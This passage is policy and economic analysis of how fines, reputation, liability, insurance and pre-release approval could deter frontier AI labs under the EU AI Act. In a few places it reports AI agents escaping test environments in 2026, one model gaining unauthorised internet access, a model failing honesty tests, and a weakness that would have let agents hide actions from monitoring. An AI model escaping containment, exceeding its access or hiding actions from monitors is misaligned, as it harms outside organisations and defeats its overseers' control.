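How much a lab loses also depends on the kind of breach. Customers and investors rely on a lab's published safety test results when they decide whether to use its models or buy its shares. If the Commission found that a lab had falsified those results, the case would resemble false accounting more than pollution, and the lab could lose heavily even if no accident had followed. A lab that had honestly reported weak safeguards might lose less, because it would not have deceived anyone.

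Companies may also repair their reputation without doing much for the people they harmed. Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, examined what firms did after their serious environmental or social misconduct became public. The firms took more steps to improve their image, but these steps typically didn't benefit the victims and seemed to target consumers, whatever the violation. Similarly, if an AI lab's model helped someone attack a hospital, the lab might respond by announcing better privacy settings for its users.

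### Labs without a share price

OpenAI and Mistral are private, so they have no daily share price to show how investors react to bad news. Their valuations change when they raise money or let employees sell shares. That may happen months later, and by then new models and new accounts will also have affected the price. A private lab can also wait for bad publicity to fade before raising more money. But a lab that needs money urgently has to face a few large investors who can ask detailed questions.

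Anthropic has had a public share price only since November 2026. To use Armour and colleagues' method, researchers would first need about a year of trading, and the company's valuation swings so widely that a fall of 1% or 2% would be hard to attribute to any particular cause. Armour and colleagues overcame such noise in their British study by averaging 40 cases. Researchers can't yet do the same for frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and the Commission hasn't fined any.

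Investors can sell shares in a large group such as Alphabet, but its share price mostly reflects its advertising business. An adverse finding about Gemini could therefore badly hurt the AI business while barely moving the share price.

### The pauses of 2026

The labs' response after their AI agents escaped in 2026 is the closest thing to a test of how reputation affects them when there is no fine. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic said the same month that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments.

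In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It also reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

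OpenAI called off the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still cites Astra as an example of the company holding back a model that needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

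These steps were probably expensive. OpenAI was taking in about $3.3 billion a month. If the new model would have raised sales by 5%, holding it back for October and November cost about $330 million in sales. At the 45% margin estimated for Anthropic, that is about $150 million in profit. On the worked example's assumptions, the expected cost of OpenAI's maximum fine is only $52 million. The 5% is a guess, but OpenAI seems to have given up more than the prospect of a fine could justify.

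Reputational damage is an obvious explanation, but there is little sign that customers were leaving. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's $10 billion quarter. Anthropic's sales rose by 47% in the same quarter, and in November it sold its shares for more than it had first proposed. OpenAI raised money at a lower valuation than it had sought, but its losses could easily account for that. Sales and valuations might have risen faster without the incidents, and some customers may have stayed because the labs reacted quickly.

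The victims were mostly outsiders, so the older studies would have predicted a mild reaction. But GPT-6.1 Astra threatened OpenAI's customers more directly. A dishonest model is a bad product, and complaints after its release could have cost OpenAI more than a delay. On this reading, OpenAI held the model back partly for the same reason a carmaker holds back a faulty car. It might have acted differently if the model had been honest and obedient but too helpful to criminals.

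Fear of regulation is also a plausible motive. The Commission's power to impose fines took effect between the Hugging Face break-in and the first announced pause, and in August officials asked leading developers whether their models could escape from test environments. Releasing a model that had failed the company's own tests would have made negligence, or even intent, much easier to prove. The expected fine was small, so OpenAI may have worried more about a market order or harsher laws, in America as well as Europe.

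Pressure from staff is harder to assess because most of it happens in private. Safety researchers are well placed to object to a model's release, and managers probably know that a resignation in protest could attract as much attention as a fine. But other employees have good reason to want the model released, including the value of their shares.

The companies say they were worried about safety. This explanation is worth taking seriously, because the people running these labs have warned about such dangers for years and the escapes showed that their safeguards didn't work. However, the evidence comes largely from the companies themselves. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it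 had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

All these motives favoured pausing in 2026, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Commercial caution would be a much less convincing explanation if OpenAI still kept GPT-6.1 Astra back after a competitor took its customers with a better model. The pauses also came when labs were under close scrutiny after the incidents, so they are weak evidence of how a lab behaves when it runs a superficial evaluation and nothing goes wrong.

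### What a small fine can reveal

A fine of a few million euros would still come with an official decision that the lab had broken the law, intentionally or negligently. How much this decision adds to the fine's effect depends on what people already know. In the British cases, investors usually first heard of the misconduct from the announcement. Newspapers had covered the escapes of AI agents for months, so customers would learn little from a fine for them. Customers could learn a great deal from a fine for a superficial evaluation, but the AI Office is least likely to discover that breach.

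The Commission may be able to deter AI companies before it imposes a fine. In Karpoff, Lee and Martin's sample, shares fell by 9.6% on average when the authorities first disclosed a case and by 4.9% when they announced its resolution. If investors in AI companies react similarly, the public opening of proceedings could cost a lab more than the decision that ends them. The loss would also come years earlier, so the lab would discount it less. However, a company could suffer this loss and later turn out to have done nothing wrong.

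The first fine on an AI lab could also influence other labs, even if it were well below the cap, provided the decision made clear what the fined lab should have done. Paper mills in Shimshack and Ward's study likewise responded when a regulator fined another mill.

### When a fine closes the matter

A weak fine can also reassure investors, because it ends the uncertainty about whether a worse penalty is coming. This may be why Facebook's shares rose on news of its 2019 settlement. Karpoff, Lee and Martin found a similar pattern across many companies, with shares falling by 15% on average when the authorities disclosed an open case, but by only 6.7% when the first official news was that the case was already resolved. They suggest that the resolved cases may have been less serious or may have left investors with less to worry about, but their data don't separate the two explanations.

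The size of a fine may matter less to a lab's reputation than whether the case is still open. Armour and colleagues did not find smaller reputational losses after smaller payments, which suggests that investors don't take a small fine as proof of a trivial breach. But a lab that pays €5 million and hears no more can tell its customers that the regulator has investigated the problem and dealt with it, which could be worth more to the lab than the fine.

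A small fine can make a company's staff feel less strongly that breaking the rule is wrong. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began fining parents a small amount for collecting their children late. Late collections roughly doubled at those six centres and stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare.

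Companies routinely put prices on things, so a fine may change their attitude less than it changed the parents'. But some engineers at AI labs comply with safety rules because they think it is right, and a low price could make it harder for them to argue against a profitable launch. The Commission can reduce this risk by publishing what the lab did in enough detail for customers to judge it. It can also pair the fine with a measure under Article 93, so that the lab still has something to fix and faces another fine if it doesn't.

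## Fines and catastrophic harm

Customers and investors seem to react weakly when a company harms only outsiders, so most of the deterrence against accidents that would hurt the public has to come from the law. The worst of these accidents could cause damage worth more than everything the responsible company owns, and far more than the largest fine the Commission can impose under the AI Act.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

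Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages it is liable for. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled how this affects precautions and noted that it can happen to firms as well as individuals.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a precaution that costs $1 billion and removes the risk is well worth taking. But a developer with assets of $20 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss from an accident is only $200 million. Skipping the precaution saves it $800 million on average. The developer would need assets of more than $100 billion for the threat of paying damages to make the precaution worthwhile.

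The problem is smaller if the developer pays only when it is at fault. Suppose the precaution only halves the risk. Under strict liability, a developer that takes the precaution still pays if the accident happens, so the precaution is worthwhile only if the developer has at least $200 billion in assets. Under a fault rule, it owes nothing once it has taken the precaution, so $100 billion is enough.

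Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could and that many of the start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI. This has since changed for the largest labs. Anthropic could now pay $20 billion out of its reserves, although Mistral probably still couldn't. Even a valuation of $1.5 trillion would do little to help Anthropic pay a liability of $1 trillion, because investors would hardly value the company that highly after such an accident.

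Trout doubts that a shortage of assets is the main problem. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders distort decisions at least as much as a shortage of assets does. If he is right, making sure that a developer can pay will not be enough to make it careful.

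### Liability or safety rules

Governments can make companies pay for the harm they cause or tell them in advance what precautions to take. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

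Frontier labs understand their models better than officials do, which favours liability because it leaves the labs to choose the precautions. Rules have the advantage at least for the largest accidents, where a developer might be unable to pay the damages. They also have the advantage where a developer might escape a lawsuit, since the victims of an engineered disease might never learn that a model had helped to create it. Liability usually costs less to run, because courts act only after an accident while inspectors have to check everyone. But there are few frontier developers to inspect, and supervising them costs little compared with an expected harm of $10 billion.

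Shavell (1983) concluded in a working paper that the state should constrain activities directly when they pose significant hazards to health or the environment, but he didn't think rules alone were enough. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), regulators set imperfect rules because they lack information, and liability is too weak because some injurers escape lawsuits or can't pay. Using both in the model is generally better than using either alone.

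The AI Act's duties for the most capable models are safety rules of this kind, and fines are one way to enforce them. But the fines are limited, which raises the question of how they compare with the harm.

### A 1% chance of a trillion-dollar loss

The table compares the maximum fines for several developers with the expected harm of $10 billion. The last column uses the worked example's assumptions of a 20% chance of a fine and a three-year delay before the company pays it.

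| | Fine cap | Cap as a share of $10 billion | Expected cost of the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 2026 | €15 million | 0.15% | €2 million |
| Anthropic, 2026 | $138 million | 1.4% | $18 million |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $392 million | 3.9% | $52 million |
| Anthropic, likely in 2027 | $1.5 billion | 15% | $197 million |
| Alphabet, 2026 | $12.1 billion | 121% | $1.6 billion |

Only Alphabet's cap exceeds the expected harm, and only if the Commission can count the whole group's turnover. Even then, Alphabet would have to be nearly certain of paying the maximum for its expected fine to match the expected harm. If a company had a 20% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be $50 billion to match that harm. The cap would reach that amount only for a company with annual sales of about $1.7 trillion, more than twice Amazon's.

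The 1% and the $1 trillion are invented, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence. But even if the chance of the accident were ten times smaller, the expected harm would be $1 billion, still several times the 2026 cap for OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Fining the missing precaution

This comparison isn't decisive, because under Article 101 the Commission fines companies for breaching their duties rather than for causing catastrophes. It can fine a developer that skipped an evaluation even if the model never harms anyone, just as the police can fine a driver for speeding when there was no crash.

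To deter such a breach, the expected fine only has to exceed what the developer gains from it, however great the danger. Skipping an evaluation saves perhaps €1.4 million. Even the €15 million cap is therefore high enough to deter it, though the evaluation might have led the developer to remove $10 billion of expected harm.

A fine for a breach has two other advantages over liability for harm. The developer pays while it is still solvent, however large the possible catastrophe. The fine's deterrent effect also doesn't depend on what the developer believes about the danger. Under liability, managers who think a catastrophe is practically impossible will ignore the prospect of paying for one. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, because they hesitate least. Those developers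 can still recognize that the AI Office may notice a missing evaluation.

The low cap is not a serious objection for duties that cost little to meet. The duty to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to enforce with fines. Suppose the evaluation shows that the model needs another month of work, and that releasing it a month early is worth $5 billion to Anthropic, as in the earlier hypothetical. The delay would prevent $10 billion of expected harm and cost society less than $5 billion, because much of what Anthropic gains from a lead comes at its rivals' expense. But with a 20% chance of a fine in three years, the fine would have to exceed $38 billion to remove Anthropic's gain from releasing early. That is about 25 times its likely cap for 2027.

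The two kinds of duty also depend on each other. An evaluation reduces risk only if the developer acts on the results. If fines can make a developer run the evaluation but not delay the launch, they will mainly produce better records of the risks the developer goes on to take.

### Penalties that come too late

If a catastrophe is bad enough, nobody will collect a penalty for it. The company may be bankrupt, the courts may have stopped working, or, in the most extreme case, everyone may be dead. A penalty that applies only after such a catastrophe gives a developer no reason to prevent one.

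This objection mostly does not apply to fines for breaches. In the example, there is a 99% chance that no catastrophe happens and the Commission can collect the fine as usual, so the chance of a catastrophe reduces the expected fine by only 1%. A bigger difficulty is that the Commission would have to discover the breach without an accident to alert it.

A developer's own predictions could further weaken the threat of a fine. Some people at frontier labs expect AI to transform the economy within a few years. If a manager believes, rightly or wrongly, that the winner of the AI race will soon be extraordinarily rich or powerful, a fine of a few hundred million dollars in 2030 will seem unimportant.

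### Racing a rival

A developer may also break a rule because it thinks that a competitor will release a dangerous system anyway. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two identical competitors to deploy artificial general intelligence, which he takes to be AI that can do all the cognitive tasks people can. The model has five quantities:

- **V** is the value of the system if it is safe;
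- **π** is the chance that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research;
- **D** is what each competitor loses in a catastrophe;
- **I** is the cost of deploying the system;
- **S** is the share of the value that goes to the competitor that comes second.

The expected payoffs are

first: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

second: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a competitor compares coming first with coming second. A larger catastrophe therefore gives the competitor no extra reason to wait.

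Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the system has a 90% chance of being safe, deploying it costs $50 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each competitor $1 trillion. Each competitor would then rather deploy first than come second if the system is worth more than $56 billion. But a competitor expects to gain from deploying it only if it is worth more than $167 billion, and the two together expect to gain only if it is worth more than $278 billion. Between $56 billion and $167 billion, each competitor would deploy a system it expects to lose money on, because it expects to lose even more if the other goes first. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and it widens as the loss from a catastrophe (D) grows.

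A penalty that only the first developer to deploy pays doesn't cancel out. Tan proposes that developers deposit money and forfeit it if they deploy a system without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. Forfeiting the deposit would work much like an AI Act fine. He calculates that the deposit would have to be twice D, or $2 trillion in the example, and admits that nobody could post that much.

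However, his equation applies the penalty only when the system turns out to be unsafe, which doesn't match his description. If the developer is certain to forfeit the deposit for deploying without a certificate, the same reasoning gives 2 × (1 − π) × D, or $200 billion. That is a tenth as much but still far above any fine under the Act. Alphabet's maximum of $12.1 billion, paid at once and with certainty, would raise the point at which it deploys from $56 billion to $69 billion. Anthropic's likely 2027 cap would raise it by less than $2 billion.

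The model's conclusions depend on strong assumptions. It assumes that the competitors are identical and care only about average outcomes, that the winner takes nearly everything, and that a catastrophe hurts both equally. Most importantly, it assumes that each competitor expects the other to deploy if it waits itself. If the rival is years behind or would also hold back, waiting avoids the catastrophe, and D affects the decision again. Tan contrasts his result with Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model of the stage before a race begins, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

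So far, frontier AI labs have repeatedly overtaken one another, and several have large and growing sales, so the race has not had a single winner. Tan also predicts that a limited disaster will not slow a race unless it changes the competitors' payoffs, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work for a matter of weeks after their agents escaped in 2026. Such short pauses are modest evidence against Tan's model, but they suggest that developers don't always treat a rival's progress as a reason to keep going.

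Concern about safety can make a race worse. In Tan's model, a developer that considers itself more careful than its rival has an extra reason to go first. If it thinks the rival's system would be one percentage point more likely to cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, and it counts that loss as its own, going first is worth an additional $10 billion to it. A fine of $1.5 billion would not outweigh that, and the managers may feel they are right to risk it.

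A fine can help if a lab's competitors face it too, since the lab then has less to fear from waiting. But the Commission can fine only companies that sell in the EU. A Chinese or American developer that keeps its most capable model for domestic customers would be outside its reach.

Tan's other solution is to share the prize. In the example, if the competitor that comes second were guaranteed 40% of the system's value, neither would deploy until the system was worth $278 billion. Competitors would have to make a binding agreement before anyone knew who would win, and it would probably have to include both American and Chinese developers as well as competitors within each country. It would also need a way to check how close each competitor was to deploying, since one that feared its rival was about to deploy might rush to deploy first.

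### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes a developer pay towards an accident before it happens. In his 2025 article, Trout recommends that governments require the few frontier developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against specified catastrophes. Under his proposal, developers couldn't meet the requirement through insurance companies they own, as large groups often do. Insurers couldn't exclude the worst risks, such as biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, which ordinary policies almost always leave out.

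Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of such risk for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the sum insured. He expects them to refuse to cover more than $500 million. He therefore wants the AI companies to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He also wants governments to threaten that if the companies don't do this, the insurance industry will have to create a joint insurer.

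If the new insurer charged 10% a year for $2 billion of cover, the premium would be $200 million a year, more than Anthropic's 2026 fine cap. Anthropic would pay it whether or not it broke a rule, so the incentive to be careful would come from the discount for good safety. Cutting the rate from 10% to 6% would save Anthropic $80 million a year. That is ample reason to run proper evaluations, but not enough to give up a month's head start worth $5 billion. The insurer would have more influence if it could refuse cover, because the developer could not legally operate without it.

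The discount works only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, shows that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and weakens those incentives when they can't. This is a serious objection for frontier AI, because insurers have almost no record of past losses and most of the experts work for the labs. Trout replies that an insurer could require particular safeguards, and that engineers from the labs could work for the mutual temporarily. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he says it did not fund the research.

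Insurance also can't cover the largest losses. The $1 trillion accident is 50 times what Trout considers commercially insurable from one company, and would use up nearly all the spare capital of American property and casualty insurers.

### The nuclear precedent

Trout's 2024 paper takes nuclear power as its model. In the United States, the operator of a nuclear plant pays for an accident regardless of fault, nobody else is liable, and the law limits the total liability. Each operator buys private insurance. If an accident exceeds that cover, every operator in the country contributes, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Trout proposes similar rules for AI events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have.

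Bankruptcy already caps a developer's liability, so a legal cap is less of a favour to the industry than it sounds. Trout argues that a legal cap well above what a developer could pay, backed by compulsory insurance, would work better than relying on bankruptcy. He thinks a cap far above $200 billion would make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care. Making only the developer liable would also reduce litigation and let insurers concentrate their money on fewer policies.

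Nuclear insurers employ engineers to inspect plants, and an operator's premium depends partly on the results. The industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the nuclear regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. This suggests that competitors will police one another when an accident at one plant could ruin them all.

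The effect of insurance is hard to isolate, however, because American nuclear plants also need a government licence and have government inspectors. Their operators rarely compete to launch a new product first and can share safety methods without losing customers. Frontier labs would be more reluctant to let rivals inspect their work. And if only developers were liable, the businesses that use their models would have less reason to be careful.

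### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil addresses harms too large to insure. Courts can't make a developer pay after the worst accidents, so he wants them to charge for the risk of such accidents when a related but smaller one happens. The developer would pay punitive damages on top of compensation, even if it had not acted maliciously or recklessly.

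Suppose again that a release carries $10 billion of expected harm from a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose the release also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident through the same weakness. Punitive damages of $50 billion for each smaller accident would then make the developer pay the full $10 billion on average. One such accident might be an AI agent breaking into other companies' systems, which does limited damage but shows that the developer can't reliably control its models.

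Weil's proposal for punitive damages avoids the problem that nobody can collect after a catastrophe, and it gives developers a reason to reduce even risks that no regulator has thought of. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts would disagree by a factor of a hundred or more. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that they should seldom reach ten times the compensation. Most EU countries don't allow them in ordinary cases. A penalty of $50 billion would also exceed what most developers can pay, which is one reason Weil combines his proposal with compulsory insurance.

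### Making managers pay

A fine that is trivial for a trillion-dollar company could ruin one of its managers. Since 2016, Britain has required banks to name a senior manager responsible for each important area, and regulators can fine or ban managers who don't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. A manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can, in theory, go to prison for up to seven years.

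In a simple economic model, fining a company has the same effect as fining its manager, because the company can adjust the manager's pay to cancel the difference. A lab eager for an early release could promise to cover its executives' fines or buy them insurance. The equivalence fails when either the company or the manager can't pay, or when the law forbids the company to reimburse the manager. Bans and prison sentences are also hard to compensate for, and they would matter to founders too rich to worry about fines.

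Personal liability under the AI Act would be most useful if a named executive had to certify that the company had run its evaluations honestly. It is easier to prove that a certificate is false than that a safeguard is inadequate. Liability for bad judgement about risk would be less fair, because the standard is unclear, and it might drive careful people out of the safety jobs where labs most need them. Companies could also give formal responsibility to a compliance officer who has no power to stop a launch.

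### Approval before release

The EU doesn't let companies sell medicines until regulators have approved them. A similar system for frontier models would change who suffers from delay. Under the AI Act, a lab can release a model while the Commission spends years investigating it. If the lab needed approval first, it would have to wait until officials had the evidence they wanted, which would give it a strong reason to supply that evidence quickly. Releasing a model without approval would also be obvious, so regulators would almost certainly detect it.

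Approval therefore suits the costly duty that fines enforce badly. Its weakness, which Shavell identified in all safety regulation, is that officials may not know enough. A small AI Office could miss a problem and approve a dangerous model, and the developer could then point to the approval if anyone complained. Approval before release also does nothing about accidents during training or models that a lab uses only internally.

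Governments could license private companies to do the testing. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models such a market and finds a problem with paying testers only for catching unsafe developers. Good testers deter the developers, find little to catch and earn nothing, so they stop investing in better methods. The paper recommends paying testers by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. The same reasoning suggests that the amount the AI Office collects in fines is a poor measure of its performance.

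### When penalties are too large

Making fines enormous because small ones deter too little can discourage developers from reporting their own accidents, and the AI Office relies on those reports. Suppose a lab thinks that reporting an incident brings a 50% chance of a fine, while hiding it brings a 5% chance of two fines of the same size, one for the incident and one for hiding it. It expects to pay half a fine if it reports and a tenth of one if it doesn't. If all the fines were ten times larger, the lab would expect to save ten times as much money by hiding the incident.

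The usual remedy is leniency for those who report. Under EU competition law, the first member of a cartel to confess can escape any fine. In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential safety programme can generally avoid a penalty for it. Article 101 of the AI Act doesn't list voluntary reporting among the factors the Commission must consider when setting a fine, though the Commission could probably take it into account when judging whether a fine is proportionate. A published leniency policy would give the labs more reassurance.

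Large penalties could also strengthen the biggest companies. A turnover-based cap largely avoids this, but the fixed €15 million is half a year's sales for a provider with a turnover of €30 million. Compulsory insurance would be a greater burden. A $200 million premium is less than two days of sales for Anthropic, but about half of Mistral's annual sales at its February 2026 rate. Shavell notes that financial requirements can keep out companies with few assets even when their work is worth doing. Trout proposes exempting developers below the frontier, or increasing the required cover with the scale of a developer's operations.

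Finally, a developer that fears a huge fine for breaking a vague rule may hold back safe models. In the model by Bova and colleagues, strict oversight is harmful when the risk of disaster is low and cutting precautions saves a lot of time, because society then loses more from the delay than it gains in safety. Nobody knows in advance which AI models meet those conditions. This is a good argument against fines of $38 billion for breaching a duty that competent engineers interpret differently, but a weak one against a modest fine for leaving out an evaluation.
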